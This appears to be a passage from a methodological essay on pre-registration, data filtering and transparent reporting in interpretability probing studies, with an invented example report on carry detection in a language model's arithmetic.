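The most practical design for a probing study is to split the data in two before looking at it, keeping closely related items in the same part. The researcher can explore the first part freely, including by changing filters and searching for the best layer. She then fixes the plan, including which result would count as a failure, and runs it once on the second part.

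She should expect the effect to shrink, because she chose the layer partly for its high score in the first part, and she should allow for this when deciding how much data to set aside. If the true effect is half as large as it first appeared, she will need about four times as many measurements to detect it with the same reliability.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) shows one way to keep exploration separate from confirmation. Each model had its own plan, which listed the layers chosen on the exploration data and set numerical pass marks for the confirmatory predictions. The researchers locked each plan before they had any held-out results for that model. They used lessons from earlier models to set later pass marks, which is sensible, but a pass is weaker evidence if the mark was made easier after an earlier failure.

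In its later studies, *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) used software that opened the sealed test sets only if the plan was locked and unchanged. The researchers used each test set once. They amended one plan seven minutes after filing it, following two short trial runs but before any evaluation, and disclosed the change. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) trained extra copies of its networks from new random seeds and left them unexamined for a later replication.

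Confirming a result on new data from the same model helps rule out chance, while repeating the test on another model shows whether the result is general. A failure on the second model is harder to interpret, because that model may use a different algorithm, as the Clock and Pizza networks seemed to. It is therefore best to do both and to register a procedure for finding the right layer, since layer 9 of a 12-layer model has no obvious counterpart in a 28-layer model.

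### A sample report

Researchers can report how they reached their result whether or not they registered a plan. Readers need the number of items before and after each filter, the thresholds and the reasons for them, and the results on the dropped data. They also need to know every configuration the researchers tried, how thoroughly they tuned the controls, and which choices they made after seeing results.

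Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model carries when it adds. She changes the units digit of one number so that the carry changes, then patches activations from the changed sum into the original. The effect is the rise in the log odds of the tens digit that the changed sum requires. As a control, she changes the units digit without changing the carry. Her report could look like this:

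| Item | Invented report |
|---|---|
| Data | 10,000 random sums of three-digit numbers, half for exploration and half for confirmation |
| Filters, confirmation half | 5,000 sums at the start; 4,400 allow both kinds of change; 2,700 of these have at least 50% probability on the right answer before and after the change; 2,500 of these have no further carry into the hundreds |
| Reasons | The method needs both changes; wrong answers add noise; further carries gave erratic results during exploration |
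| Effect in kept sums | 1.20 (control: 0.20) |
| Effect in dropped sums | 0.50 for the 1,700 that failed the 50% threshold and 0.90 for the 200 with a further carry (control: 0.20 for both); no measurement possible for the other 600 |
| Other thresholds | Effect of 1.12 at 30% and 1.24 at 70% |
| Configurations tried | 8 layers × 3 positions in the text = 24, all on the exploration half; effects from 0.05 to 1.50, with all 24 in an appendix |
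| Tuning of the control | The same 24 configurations, with the best chosen on the exploration half |
| Registered pass mark | At least 0.60 above the control |
| Second model | 0.55 (control: 0.20), which fails |
| Choices made after seeing results | During exploration: the third filter, the location and the pass mark. During confirmation: a comparison of sums that were wrong by exactly 10 with other errors, labelled exploratory |
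| Claim | In the first model, activations at this location carry information that affects the tens digit as carrying predicts. The second model did not pass the same test |

With these figures, readers can work out what the filters did. Over all 4,400 sums that allow a measurement, the average effect is

(2,500 × 1.20 + 1,700 × 0.50 + 200 × 0.90) / 4,400 ≈ 0.92

The last two filters therefore raised the effect by about 30%, from 0.92 to 1.20, while the control stayed at 0.20, so they enlarged an effect that was already there. The fall from 1.50 during exploration to 1.20 is unsurprising, since she had picked the best of 24 locations.

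She could have written a much more impressive paper without any false numbers by reporting the effect of 1.50, mentioning only the filter that removed 200 sums, and leaving out the second model.

### Existing standards

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, recommends six standards for probing studies. Researchers should report control tasks, use the simplest adequate probe, test whether the information affects the network's output, and show trends across layers as well as results for the best layer. They should also distinguish information that a network encodes from information it uses, and check whether results hold across random seeds and data splits.

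These are good standards, but none of the six requires researchers to report how much data they dropped or how many configurations they tried for the controls. Elsewhere in the review, Barez and colleagues do criticise hand-picked examples and missing baselines, and their general evaluation protocol requires researchers to discuss failures. They also suggest measuring how much a result depends on tuning:

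sensitivity = (highest result − lowest result) / average result

Sensitivity is easy to calculate, but it tends to rise with the number of configurations tried. Take the earlier probe, whose true accuracy is 70% in every configuration, with independent chance errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected gap between its best and worst scores is about 4.6 points after 5 configurations and 10 points after 100. Its sensitivity rises from about 0.07 to 0.14, even though tuning makes no real difference. Researchers should therefore report the number of configurations alongside the sensitivity.

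Hofman and colleagues mention two other reporting standards. Dodge and colleagues (2019) recommend reporting a model's validation performance as a function of the computing budget, so that readers can compare methods at equal effort. Suppose a researcher tries four configurations of a probe on a trained network and gets 60%, 70%, 72% and 74%. If she had tried only two of them, chosen at random, her best score would have averaged 72.7%. If she tries two configurations on a control network and the better one scores 72%, the gap at equal effort is 0.7 points, whereas comparing the best scores directly would give 2 points.

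The other is REFORMS (Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for research that uses the performance of machine learning models to support scientific claims. It doesn't cover research on machine learning methods themselves. Many probing studies seem to fit its purpose, because they use a probe's accuracy as evidence about a network. But Hofman and colleagues point out that reporting checklists don't necessarily change how researchers plan their work.

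### Do these practices change results?

The evidence from other fields is mixed. Vaccaro is optimistic that pre-registration has reduced bias, while Maziarz reviewed the evidence and found conflicting results. A comparison of clinical trials before and after 2000, when registration became mandatory, suggests that registration somewhat reduced the bias towards publishing positive results. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) concluded that an analysis plan can reduce selective analysis if it is detailed enough. Registered reports look more promising than ordinary pre-registration, but researchers still dispute how well either works.

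These comparisons can't easily isolate the effect of registration. Clinical research may have changed in other ways around 2000, and Hofman and colleagues note that researchers who choose to register may already be more careful than those who don't. Maziarz cites another comparison, in which meta-analyses in psychology found significantly larger effects than pre-registered replications by many laboratories in 12 of 15 cases. The replications also differed from the earlier studies in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much registration contributed.

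There seems to be no published comparison of registered and unregistered interpretability studies, only individual examples. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a registered study of a geometric property of the language model Gemma, reports the opposite of what it set out to show. The list of registered predictions in *Natural Ungrokking* includes failures as well as successes. Registered studies can therefore publish unwelcome results, but we don't know whether these researchers would have hidden them without registration. A useful first test would be to rerun matched samples of registered and unregistered studies on new data and compare how much their effects shrink.
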